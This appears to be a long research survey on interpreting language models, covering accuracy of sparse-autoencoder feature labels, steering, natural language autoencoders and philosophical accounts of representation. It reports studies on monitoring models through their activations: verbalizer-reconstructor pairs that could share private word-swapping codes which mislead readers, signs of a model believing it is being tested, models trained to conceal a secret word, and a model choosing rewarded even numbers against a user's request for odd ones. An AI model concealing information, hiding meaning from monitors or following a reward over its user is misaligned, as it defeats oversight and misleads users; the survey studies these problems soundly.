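| Feature active | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Feature inactive | 140 | 780 | 920 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 80 passages that activate the feature, 60 are about coffee, so its precision as a coffee detector is 75%. It is active on only those 60 of the 200 coffee passages, so its recall is 30%.

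Some studies instead treat the label as a prediction of when the feature is active, which swaps precision and recall. Someone who expects the feature to be active on all 200 coffee passages is right about 60 of them, so the label's precision is 30%. Its recall is 75%, because it covers 60 of the 80 passages that activate the feature.

Suppose the 20 passages with the strongest activations are all about coffee. A researcher who checks the label only on those passages will find it correct every time. Even a larger sample of activating passages couldn't include the 140 coffee passages that the feature misses.

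Adding five random passages helps only some of the time, since the chance that they include none of the 140 is about $0.86^5 = 0.47$. It would help even less in ordinary text, where coffee is far less common than in this example. If only one passage in 1,000 were a coffee passage that the feature misses, five random passages would include one about 0.5% of the time.

A detection test on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages still overstates how well the label fits. A judge who follows the label perfectly is right about 75% of the activating passages and 780/920, or 85%, of the others, for an average of 80%. If researchers add 99,000 passages on other subjects, none of which activate the feature, the feature's recall stays at 30% but the detection score rises to 87%. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend testing labels on hard negatives, which here would be passages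 about coffee that don't activate the feature.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found errors like these in the labels from Bills and colleagues. They audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing things the label covers, and searched a large body of text for whatever else activated the neuron. Treating the label as the prediction, they found an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

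One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and on another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on one about Thursday. Among the 300 labels, those with higher original scores were not more accurate. The correlation between score and accuracy was −0.1, although the scores covered only a narrow range.

The original scores came from ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this test with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about 2001, but random passages mention that year so rarely that the label would nearly always get a perfect score. They also found that some labels are too vague to test until someone decides what they mean. For example, English speakers disagree about whether "between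 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003.

The strongest activations are a poor sample in other ways. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from them tend to be specific but are less accurate for weaker activations. Labels written from a wider sample cover more cases but can be too broad to be informative. Oikarinen and Weng report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind its weaker activations are often very different. So testing a label on only the strongest activations may miss most of the neuron's causal effect.

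### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested labels by trying to replicate Anthropic's results on a public model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used existing SAEs for all 32 layers, with 32,768 features per layer and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

Some labels described their features well. A feature in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activation also increased across four groups of sentences, ordered from unrelated subjects, such as quantum fluctuations, to cappuccinos. It missed a few specialist words, including "portafilter" and "crema". Features for regret and for lists also behaved as labeled.

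Another feature, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", so it was active on "coffin" too. Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally went on to write about a coffin, but when they suppressed the feature, it used words like "casket" instead. This refutes the claim that the feature is active only on coffee, though it may still be active on coffee.

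They found several other labels that didn't match:

- A "Morocco" feature responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".
- A feature labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences was also active on a photographer's exposure settings.
- A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".
- A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

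Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so the examples show that labels can be badly wrong but not how often. They also show that a reader can't tell from a label alone whether it is accurate, since "references to coffee" sounds just as trustworthy as "mentions of coffee and related terms".

### One label for many features

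The coffin feature was one of three labeled "references to coffee". They were in layers 6, 19 and 29, were active on different parts of the same text and had different effects when used for steering. More than 150 features across the model had labels that mentioned coffee.

Layer 18 alone had five coffee features. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés and coffee culture. If the labels captured the differences between the features, each set of terms should have activated its own feature most strongly. After rescaling, this happened for only two of the five sets. The terms for "coffee and its cultural significance" activated the general coffee feature about four times as strongly as their own.

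*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measured how often labels repeat among 722 features labelled by human experts. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

McCann also calculated how much a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. With $N$ features, of which $n_a$ have the label $a$, the average uncertainty left after someone reads the label is

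$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a.$$

If every label were unique, $H$ would be zero. In this set it was 2.85 bits, out of the 9.5 bits needed to identify one of 722 features. Knowing the label still leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The set combines features from two models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and many of the Gemma features concern the same area of grammar. More than half of the repeated labels appear in more than one layer, and a network might well carry information about plural nouns from layer to layer. But some of the differences between features with the same label matter. According to the annotators' notes, one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra contexts, while others predict particular words such as "are" and "were".

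A detection score can't reveal this problem, because the test covers one feature at a time. If the label "plural nouns" correctly predicts when each of two features is active, both get high scores. McCann proposes comparing each feature with similar ones. The researcher pairs a passage that activates only the feature being tested with one that activates only a similar feature. A language model then uses the label to judge which passage is more likely to activate the feature being tested. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, no better than guessing.

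McCann has not yet run this test, but it should show that the coffin feature is mislabelled. Suppose a neighbouring feature responds to all coffee drinks. A passage about a coffin activates only the coffin feature, while one about espresso activates only the neighbouring feature. Given the label "references to coffee", the judge would wrongly choose the espresso passage, so the label would score well below 0.5 on such pairs.

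Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend adversarial inputs, texts designed to make a label fail. A high score on ordinary text doesn't show whether a label would still be accurate when someone writes about its subject while trying to keep the feature inactive.

### Steering with a labelled feature

So far, the tests have mostly checked whether a feature's activity predicts a property of the text. A high detection score is not evidence for two separate claims, that researchers can steer the model's output with the feature and that the network itself uses the feature when nobody intervenes.

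To steer Llama, Ronge and colleagues pushed its activations along a feature's direction. A steering coefficient sets how hard they pushed, with 0 leaving the model unchanged and negative values suppressing the feature. For the well-behaved coffee feature, a coefficient of 2 changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Other features gave stranger results:

| Feature label | Prompt | Without steering | With steering |
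|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

At a coefficient of 8, steering with the coffee and health feature also began to damage the model's grammar. No single strength was safe for every feature, since some had visible effects at 2 and others only at 10 or more. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little effect in late ones.

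Context also matters. Suppressing the feature labelled as being about hazards also removed the word "exposure" from advice about photography. In a different study, on sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the gain on a sentiment test was 37.19 points with one prompt template and 2.96 with another.

Ronge and colleagues show a single continuation for each setting, and the model chooses words with some randomness, so the switch from baseball to soccer could be partly chance. Repeated runs would show how often each answer appears, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on steering for safety.

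An experiment can also change more than the feature, because the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ differs from the original activation $x$. To change feature $i$ from strength $f_i$ to $f_i'$ and nothing else, a researcher should use

$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. Researchers who put an edited version of $\hat{x}$ into the network also introduce this difference, so some of the effect they measure may have nothing to do with the feature.

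Successful steering doesn't show that an SAE was the best way to find a direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for making Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write in a chosen language. A direction found by subtracting one average activation from another scored 84.5, while the same technique using SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

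Conversely, a feature can steer a model predictably but be hard to describe by what activates it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. Its activating passages had no simple description, and its label had a detection score of only 0.6. So they also score a label by how well it describes the change in the model's output when someone intervenes on the feature. Many features that score poorly on detection do better on this test.

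### Whether the network uses the feature

In an example from OpenAI, a neuron is active on full stops. It could be preparing the network to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The neuron would be active on exactly the same tokens in either case, so a test that uses only activations cannot distinguish the two functions.

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether a network uses its neurons as their labels suggest. For example, if a network relies on a neuron for information about years, giving the neuron its activation from a prompt about another year should change how the network completes "The year after 2023 is". In such tests, they found no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles their labels suggested.

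The network may still use information about years, since other neurons could carry it too. Their tests with simple linear read-outs, trained to predict whether a piece of text fitted a given label, support this. A read-out from 16 randomly chosen neurons scored 0.69 on a measure that combines precision and recall, almost as high as the 0.73 for a read-out from the 16 neurons with the most similar labels. The information was available in many places, so finding it in the labelled neuron was weak evidence that the network uses it there.

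How active an SAE feature is can also be a poor guide to its influence, even though SAE features were meant to be better units than neurons. Ronge and colleagues point to a footnote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that compares ways to predict how much switching off a feature will change the output. An estimate based on the feature's direct effect on the output predicted this much better than the feature's activity, which automatic labels usually rely on.

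Ronge and colleagues conclude from this that safety research should focus less on what features represent and more on what happens when someone changes them. They compare this to drug trials, which can establish that a drug works before anyone fully understands how. That standard is reasonable for a steering tool, but it doesn't help with an interpretability claim such as "the network finds the state first", which is about what the network does when nobody is steering it.

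### Rewriting the label

Defenders of SAE features can reply that a bad label is easy to fix. Someone can rename the coffin feature "words containing 'coff'" without changing the feature itself. The new label fits both the feature's activity on coffee shops and coffins and the switch to "casket" when Ronge and colleagues suppressed it. OpenAI found it could raise scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and then revise the labels.

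The same could happen in the invented coffee example. Suppose all 80 passages that activate the feature are about hot drinks in cafés, including 20 about tea, and there are 90 such passages in total. Changing the label to "hot drinks in cafés" raises the feature's precision from 75% to 100% and its recall from 30% to 89%. The poor result would then have come from the label, because the feature itself was fairly consistent.

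This reply is good and fits the hypothesis account, but anyone who gives it accepts that the original claim about the network was false. Anyone who used the coffin feature to monitor a model for talk of coffee, or labeled it "coffee" in a circuit diagram, would have to reconsider every result. Researchers also need to test the new label on new passages, because a label revised after every counterexample will always fit the cases they have already seen.

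The reply also leaves open what it means for the feature to "stand". An SAE has numbered directions whether or not any label fits them, so researchers who drop a label need other evidence that the direction matters to the network. A high score for a new label may not provide that evidence, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get similar scores.

Some features can't be described well by any label based on the text that activates them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for deciding whether a failure comes from the label or the feature. They applied it to 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each with labels from three language models. Three interpretability researchers inspected a small share of the features, and classifiers extended their judgments to the rest.

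By this method, 45–51% of the features had good labels, depending on the researcher. Another 43–46% were "noisy", meaning that the passages that activated them had no coherent pattern. Only 5–9% had passages that shared a pattern the label had missed. Rewriting labels would help with these features but not with the noisy ones, which make up most of the failures.

The exact percentages are unreliable because each researcher gave a final verdict on only 85 to 106 features, and the classifiers' judgments agreed poorly with a reference set that Kim and colleagues prepared. The researchers also chose noise more often than a missed pattern, by 61 verdicts to 20. However, the tool mostly directed them to particular features instead of a random sample, and they saw only 20 activating passages for each feature.

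When Kim and colleagues sorted the features in the reference set using only automatic scores, they misclassified 58% of the noisy ones as well-explained.

In rare cases, the label is accurate but the feature is an odd unit. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. The label "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'" might describe the first feature perfectly, but the division is arbitrary, and a researcher would notice this only by comparing the two features.

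Some features that look noisy may still have a clear function. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a feature best described by its effect on the output may need its own category. Paulo and colleagues' reputation feature might well look noisy to someone who reads only the passages that activate it. A new label for such a feature could succeed if researchers based it on what the feature makes the model produce.

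## Descriptions scored by reconstruction: natural language autoencoders

An SAE produces numbered directions, which people or language models then label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation directly into a few English sentences.

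Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a hard case for both accounts. They describe activations in sentences, which are what an explanation consists of on the hypothesis account. But training scores each description by how closely a second model can rebuild the activation from it, which measures the similarity between two lists of numbers.

### From an activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the target network:

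1. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ from one layer of the target. The activation takes the place of a word in a fixed prompt, which requests four or five snippets of text describing it. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$.
2. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads the description and nothing else, and produces a list of numbers $R(z)$ as its estimate of $h$.

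Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2.$$

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that led to close reconstructions.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only the text and not the activations, summarize each passage by listing the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations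 from the summaries.

The second safeguard penalizes changes in writing style. Šekrst and Geld explain that it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token with those it had after the warm start, and raises the loss as the difference grows. Without such safeguards, the loss doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

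Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average has a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

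An FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the description is true. The FVE weights the parts of an activation by their variance, with no extra weight for the parts people care about. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested accounted for 1% of the variance, a description that left it out would score only about 0.01 lower. Weisberg's formula, by contrast, lets a scientist choose the weights to suit a purpose.

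### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

To check that descriptions pick out states that affect the output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before the model had written the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

They edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a direction $\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$. They then pushed the real activation at the line break in that direction:

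$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

At a steering strength $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is good evidence that the activation carries information about the coming rhyme and that the model uses it, but it doesn't support the rest of the description, which also quoted a line about "my white jacket" that wasn't in the prompt. Both versions included that line, so subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes most of its effect, and the experiment could have worked just as well with any other false sentence in its place.

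Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description is a more demanding test, because reconstruction errors no longer cancel out. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when the NLA was trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

Another worry is that putting "mouse" into a description may just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment addresses this. Opus 4.6 was given a system prompt in which even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even number when the user requested an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering with the difference made odd answers more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. Steering with a random direction had less effect. The setup was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues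 could not reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model.

They conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld agree that the state affects the choice, but point out that the state could also be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer. Steering would have the same effect in each case.

### Removing true and false claims

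Many claims in NLA descriptions are false, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme are more reliable than claims about its details. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source the text did not mention.

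They tested whether the reconstructor could help detect such errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and judged whether each was true of the text. They then deleted the claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

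Šekrst and Geld think this shows that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the activation rather than to its truth. They argue that if the score measured truth, related and unrelated falsehoods would do equally badly. This doesn't follow, because a false claim can be partly true. A description that names the wrong Korean source still conveys that the text is about Korean history. That information would also help a reconstructor that responded to truth, so the deletion test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

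Their better evidence is that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions kept improving. They also point out that every deleted claim was about the input text. The test therefore provides no evidence about claims such as "the model is planning a rhyme".

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's main argument doesn't depend on how often descriptions are wrong. It runs as follows:

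1. To score well, a description has to let the reconstructor identify the activation, meaning that it lands near that activation and not near some other one.
2. A sentence can identify a state while saying something false about what the state does.
3. The score depends only on where the reconstruction lands.
4. So a good score does not show that the description is true of the state's role.

They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and "is the model deciding to soften bad news". If the reconstructor needs only the list of words, deleting the part about bad news, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score. If the extra words do change the reconstruction, they affect the score only by making the reconstruction more or less accurate.

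Šekrst and Geld also compare two descriptions of Texas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". Real activations represent much more than Texas, so they suppose an idealised reconstructor that recovers only Texas from either phrase, which gives both phrases the same score. They say that the first phrase describes Texas's role in the computation, since the model reaches Texas through Dallas, while the second only refers to Texas.

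The example could be clearer, because "the state where Dallas is" doesn't mention the computation either, so a reader would already have to know the Dallas diagram. A better pair would be "Texas, which the model will use to name a capital" and "Texas, which the model will use to name a football team", which both identify Texas but differ on its role.

The second premise is hard to deny, since a description can often pick something out without getting everything about it right. A critic could instead challenge the third premise by arguing that a plan is part of what an activation encodes, so a false description of the plan would lead the reconstructor to a different activation and lower the score. The rabbit experiment gives some support to this argument, because changing the planned word moved the reconstruction in a direction that affected the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld reply that "rabbit" gets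 credit for leading to the right region, and that a misleading word leading to the same region would get the same credit.

Their conclusion is even harder to avoid when a role depends on later layers. Suppose two networks have identical layers up to the one that the NLA reads. In the first network, later layers use the Texas direction to name the capital, and in the second they ignore it. Both have the same activations at the layer the NLA reads, so any description gets the same score for both, including "the model uses this to name the capital", which is true of only the first.

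Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related result about the meanings of the words. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Oregon" wherever it would have written "Texas", and the other way round, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before it reads them. Every reconstruction stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions learns the wrong state. More generally, if $V$ is the verbalizer and $\sigma$ is any reversible way of exchanging texts for one another,

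$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V.$$

No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that people will learn the truth from the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but a consistent swap of "Texas" and "Oregon" would survive translation. A better test for swaps is to use a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. Denamganaï did this with the NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Given Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor was no worse than Qwen's own at telling true accounts of a conversation from false ones. Given Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's on one of two versions of the test, so Gemma's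 verbalizer and reconstructor may share some private conventions.

### Starting from false summaries

Denamganaï also cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 that shows how little reconstruction can depend on whether the descriptions are true. The experimenters trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, except for the summaries in the warm start. Claude wrote ordinary summaries for the first NLA. For the second, the experimenters told Claude to identify the important features of each passage and then write false statements related to them. For example, when a passage advertised a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude's summary placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages.

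Claude Opus 4.8 rated the claims that each trained NLA made about 1,000 new passages. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the passage, because nobody has an independent record of what an activation encodes.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE from the NLA's descriptions, after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
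| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction but left the second NLA's claims roughly ten times less plausible. It made that NLA slightly more truthful and the ordinary one much less truthful.

Training was good at removing text that carried no information. In another run, the experimenters ended every summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every description, then dropped it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up some of them without helping to identify the activation. A false statement that changes with the passage can help, so training is less likely to remove it.

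The experimenters suggest two ways in which mostly false descriptions could support good reconstructions. First, a few true words may supply most of the information the reconstructor uses. Even Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which deals with the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false statements may vary with the passage in regular ways that the reconstructor can learn. In either case, the reconstruction score would not penalize the false statements.

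The experiment used a small model and less training data than Anthropic's own version, so its low rates of plausible claims probably don't apply to larger NLAs. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims, but its FVE was only 0.61.

### Telling a true account from a near miss

Denamganaï measured how much a reader can learn from the descriptions. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, along with up to eight altered versions of each account that changed one or two of its claims. A second language model, the judge, read the NLA's description of an activation from the end of the conversation and picked the account that the description supported.

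A true account can stand out from its rivals even without evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with descriptions from the wrong conversations, which gave a baseline score of 0.563. With the right descriptions the score was 0.615, which closes

$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%$$

of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. For Gemma-3-12B the figure was 26%. A judge that read the conversation itself closed 99.7% of the gap.

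The judge did much better when the rivals were accounts of other conversations, scoring 0.857 against 0.5 for guessing. The descriptions were good enough to identify the conversation but not to determine what happened in it. The NLA may not have caused all of this loss, since a simple linear read-out from the activation closed only 17% of the gap on the harder test.

A further experiment is closer to Šekrst and Geld's concern because it tests what caused an answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions that came with hints, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. Denamganaï distinguished these cases by running the same question without the hint. A linear read-out could recover from the activation whether the hint had changed the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned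 the hint, and judges reading them closed at most 8% of the gap. Such an omission may barely lower the FVE.

NLAs can do better when the hidden information is a single word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions recovered the secret word for most of the trained models.

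### The developers' advice

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a description can reconstruct an activation well and still be false. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things the activation does not encode, and nobody can trace a phrase back to a particular part of the activation. The warm-start summaries may also introduce biases. An NLA reads only one layer, and because it writes around 500 tokens for each activation, running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute.

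They advise reading the descriptions for their themes and trusting claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens. They also confirm findings by other methods. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), repeats this advice, although its subtitle describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text".

The advice worked well when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. They led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and the researchers later found evidence there, in examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

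Šekrst and Geld object that this kind of confirmation is missing where safety researchers most need it. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of this belief on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that, as expected, these signs became more common when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and less common when they steered it away. The signs also tended to become less common when the prompts were more realistic.

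Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. The steering experiment weakens this alternative, because the direction came from comparing two matched prompts, only one of which included a statement that the model was being tested. But the direction could still represent the topic of testing rather than the model's belief that it is being tested.

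### What each account can say about a description

The similarity account fits the reconstruction well. $R(z)$ is a list of numbers, like the original activation, and the FVE measures how closely such reconstructions match the originals. But an English sentence is not similar to an activation in any useful respect. On this account, the description is a means of producing a similar vector, which it can do well without being true.

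One reasonable reading of the couplet example is that the description offers a different model, a poet who has a rhyme in mind, and that the network is similar to this poet in some respects. The FVE does not measure that similarity. To assess it, researchers would need to compare how the poet and the network respond to changes, as the steering experiment began to do.

The hypothesis account treats the description as several hypotheses that need different evidence:

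| Hypothesis | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The text is a humorous poem | The text itself |
| The activation carries information about a rabbit | Reconstruction with and without the word, or a separate read-out |
| The model will use that information to choose a rhyme | Changing the activation and checking the next line |
| The model believes that it is being tested | Experiments that separate this belief from other states with similar effects |

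On this account, a description can be false even when its reconstruction is close. A single score for the whole description is also misleading, because the first hypothesis can be true while the third is false.

Šekrst and Geld propose reporting claims that identify a state separately from claims about its role, and marking claims about its role as untested until they pass an intervention. To check a claim about a role, a researcher would edit the claim and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score never supported the claim. If it does change, the researcher can steer the network with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

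## Accounts that ground representation in use

According to use-based accounts, something represents a network because people can draw conclusions about the network from it. Philosophers call studying one thing to learn about another "surrogative inference." For example, a researcher can use the Dallas diagram to predict that Claude 3.5 Haiku will answer "Sacramento" after a particular swap, without first deciding how similar the diagram is to the network or whether every label in it is literally true.

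### Suárez's two conditions

Suárez proposes two conditions that anything must meet to represent a target. It must direct its users to the target, which he calls representational force, and it must let competent and informed people draw specific inferences about the target. An inference is specific if people could not have drawn it from just any sign. An "H" written on a whiteboard to stand for Claude 3.5 Haiku meets the first condition but not the second, because nobody can learn anything about the model from the letter. A reader of the Dallas diagram who knows what the arrows mean can infer that suppressing the Dallas features will weaken the Texas features.

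The inferences don't have to be correct, so a diagram of the wrong mechanism still represents the network. In *Deflationary Representation, Inference, and Practice*, Suárez compares his view with deflationary theories of truth, which describe how people use the word "true" rather than any deeper property behind it. He likewise doesn't expect one relation to connect every model to its target.

These conditions fit diagrams better than they fit a network's own states. Astobiza distinguishes imposed representations, which people make to reason with, from intrinsic ones, which arise inside a system and guide its other parts. The Dallas diagram is imposed, while the Texas direction in Claude 3.5 Haiku is intrinsic because later layers respond to it whether or not anyone is studying the model.

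### Five entitlements

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, add that the conclusions must be justified. By their definition, a model represents a target if and only if it supports scientifically justified conclusions that answer questions about the target. The reasoning has the form "the model says that P, so C", and a scientific community has to secure five entitlements to justify it:

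- **Relevance:** the conclusions answer questions that people are asking about the target.
- **Characterization:** researchers have interpreted the parts of the model appropriately.
- **Measurement:** reliable measurements of the target supply the model's values.
- **Derivation:** P follows from the model, given that interpretation and those values.
- **No defeaters:** no fact refutes C or undercuts the step from P to C.

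In the Dallas case, characterization includes asking whether "Texas" is a fair label. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses a shortcut, which is a defeater for the conclusion, drawn from the two-step path alone, that the model can't reach "Austin" without its Texas features.

Khalifa and colleagues illustrate failed representation with Volterra's equations, which ecologists applied to nineteenth-century Canadian lynx and rabbit populations. Fur-trade records showed a ten-year cycle similar to the one the equations predict. But some of the rabbit data fitted the predator equation better than the prey equation, which would imply that the rabbits were eating the lynxes. On this account, a model represents its target poorly if few of its conclusions hold up, and doesn't represent it at all if it supports no relevant ones.

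Sartori (2026), in *Smugglers of reference*, objects that this account relies on a relation between model and target that it claims not to need. Nobody can judge whether a conclusion is relevant to a target before deciding what the target is, so the model must already stand for something. Khalifa and colleagues answer that scientists pick out the target in ordinary language while they build the model, and need no further relation. Sartori thinks this amounts to admitting the relation.

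The definition may also give a model too many targets. A hammer supports justified conclusions about the hands that can hold it, but it doesn't represent hands. Similarly, an attribution graph supports conclusions about the transcoder used to build it and about how its makers like to group features. By this definition, the graph would represent those as well as the network, which is awkward because researchers need to know whether a finding is about the network or the tool.

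Sartori also denies that representation requires justified conclusions. Cosmologists worked on the steady-state model, which has no Big Bang, for almost twenty years before they could check some of its main predictions. The detection of cosmic microwave radiation in 1964 contradicted the model, but it had still been a model of the universe. Similarly, an attribution graph may represent a network before anyone has tested it. I think the five entitlements therefore work better as a standard for good explanations than as a definition of representation.

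### DEKI and the missing key

Frigg and Nguyen (2018), in *The turn of the valve*, keep the relation that Khalifa and colleagues try to avoid. Their account, DEKI, takes its name from four steps:

1. **Denotation:** the model stands for the target.
2. **Exemplification:** the model has certain properties and draws attention to them, as a paint sample does with its colour but not its size.
3. **Keying-up:** a key translates those properties into properties that the target might have.
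4. **Imputation:** the user attributes the translated properties to the target, rightly or wrongly.

A map's scale is a simple key. At 1:50,000, it turns 3 centimetres on paper into 1.5 kilometres on the ground. Sartori gives a less obvious example from Volterra's equations, in which fishing always raises the ratio of prey to predators. Real seas are more complicated, so the key translates this result into the weaker claim that fishing makes the ratio more prone to rise.

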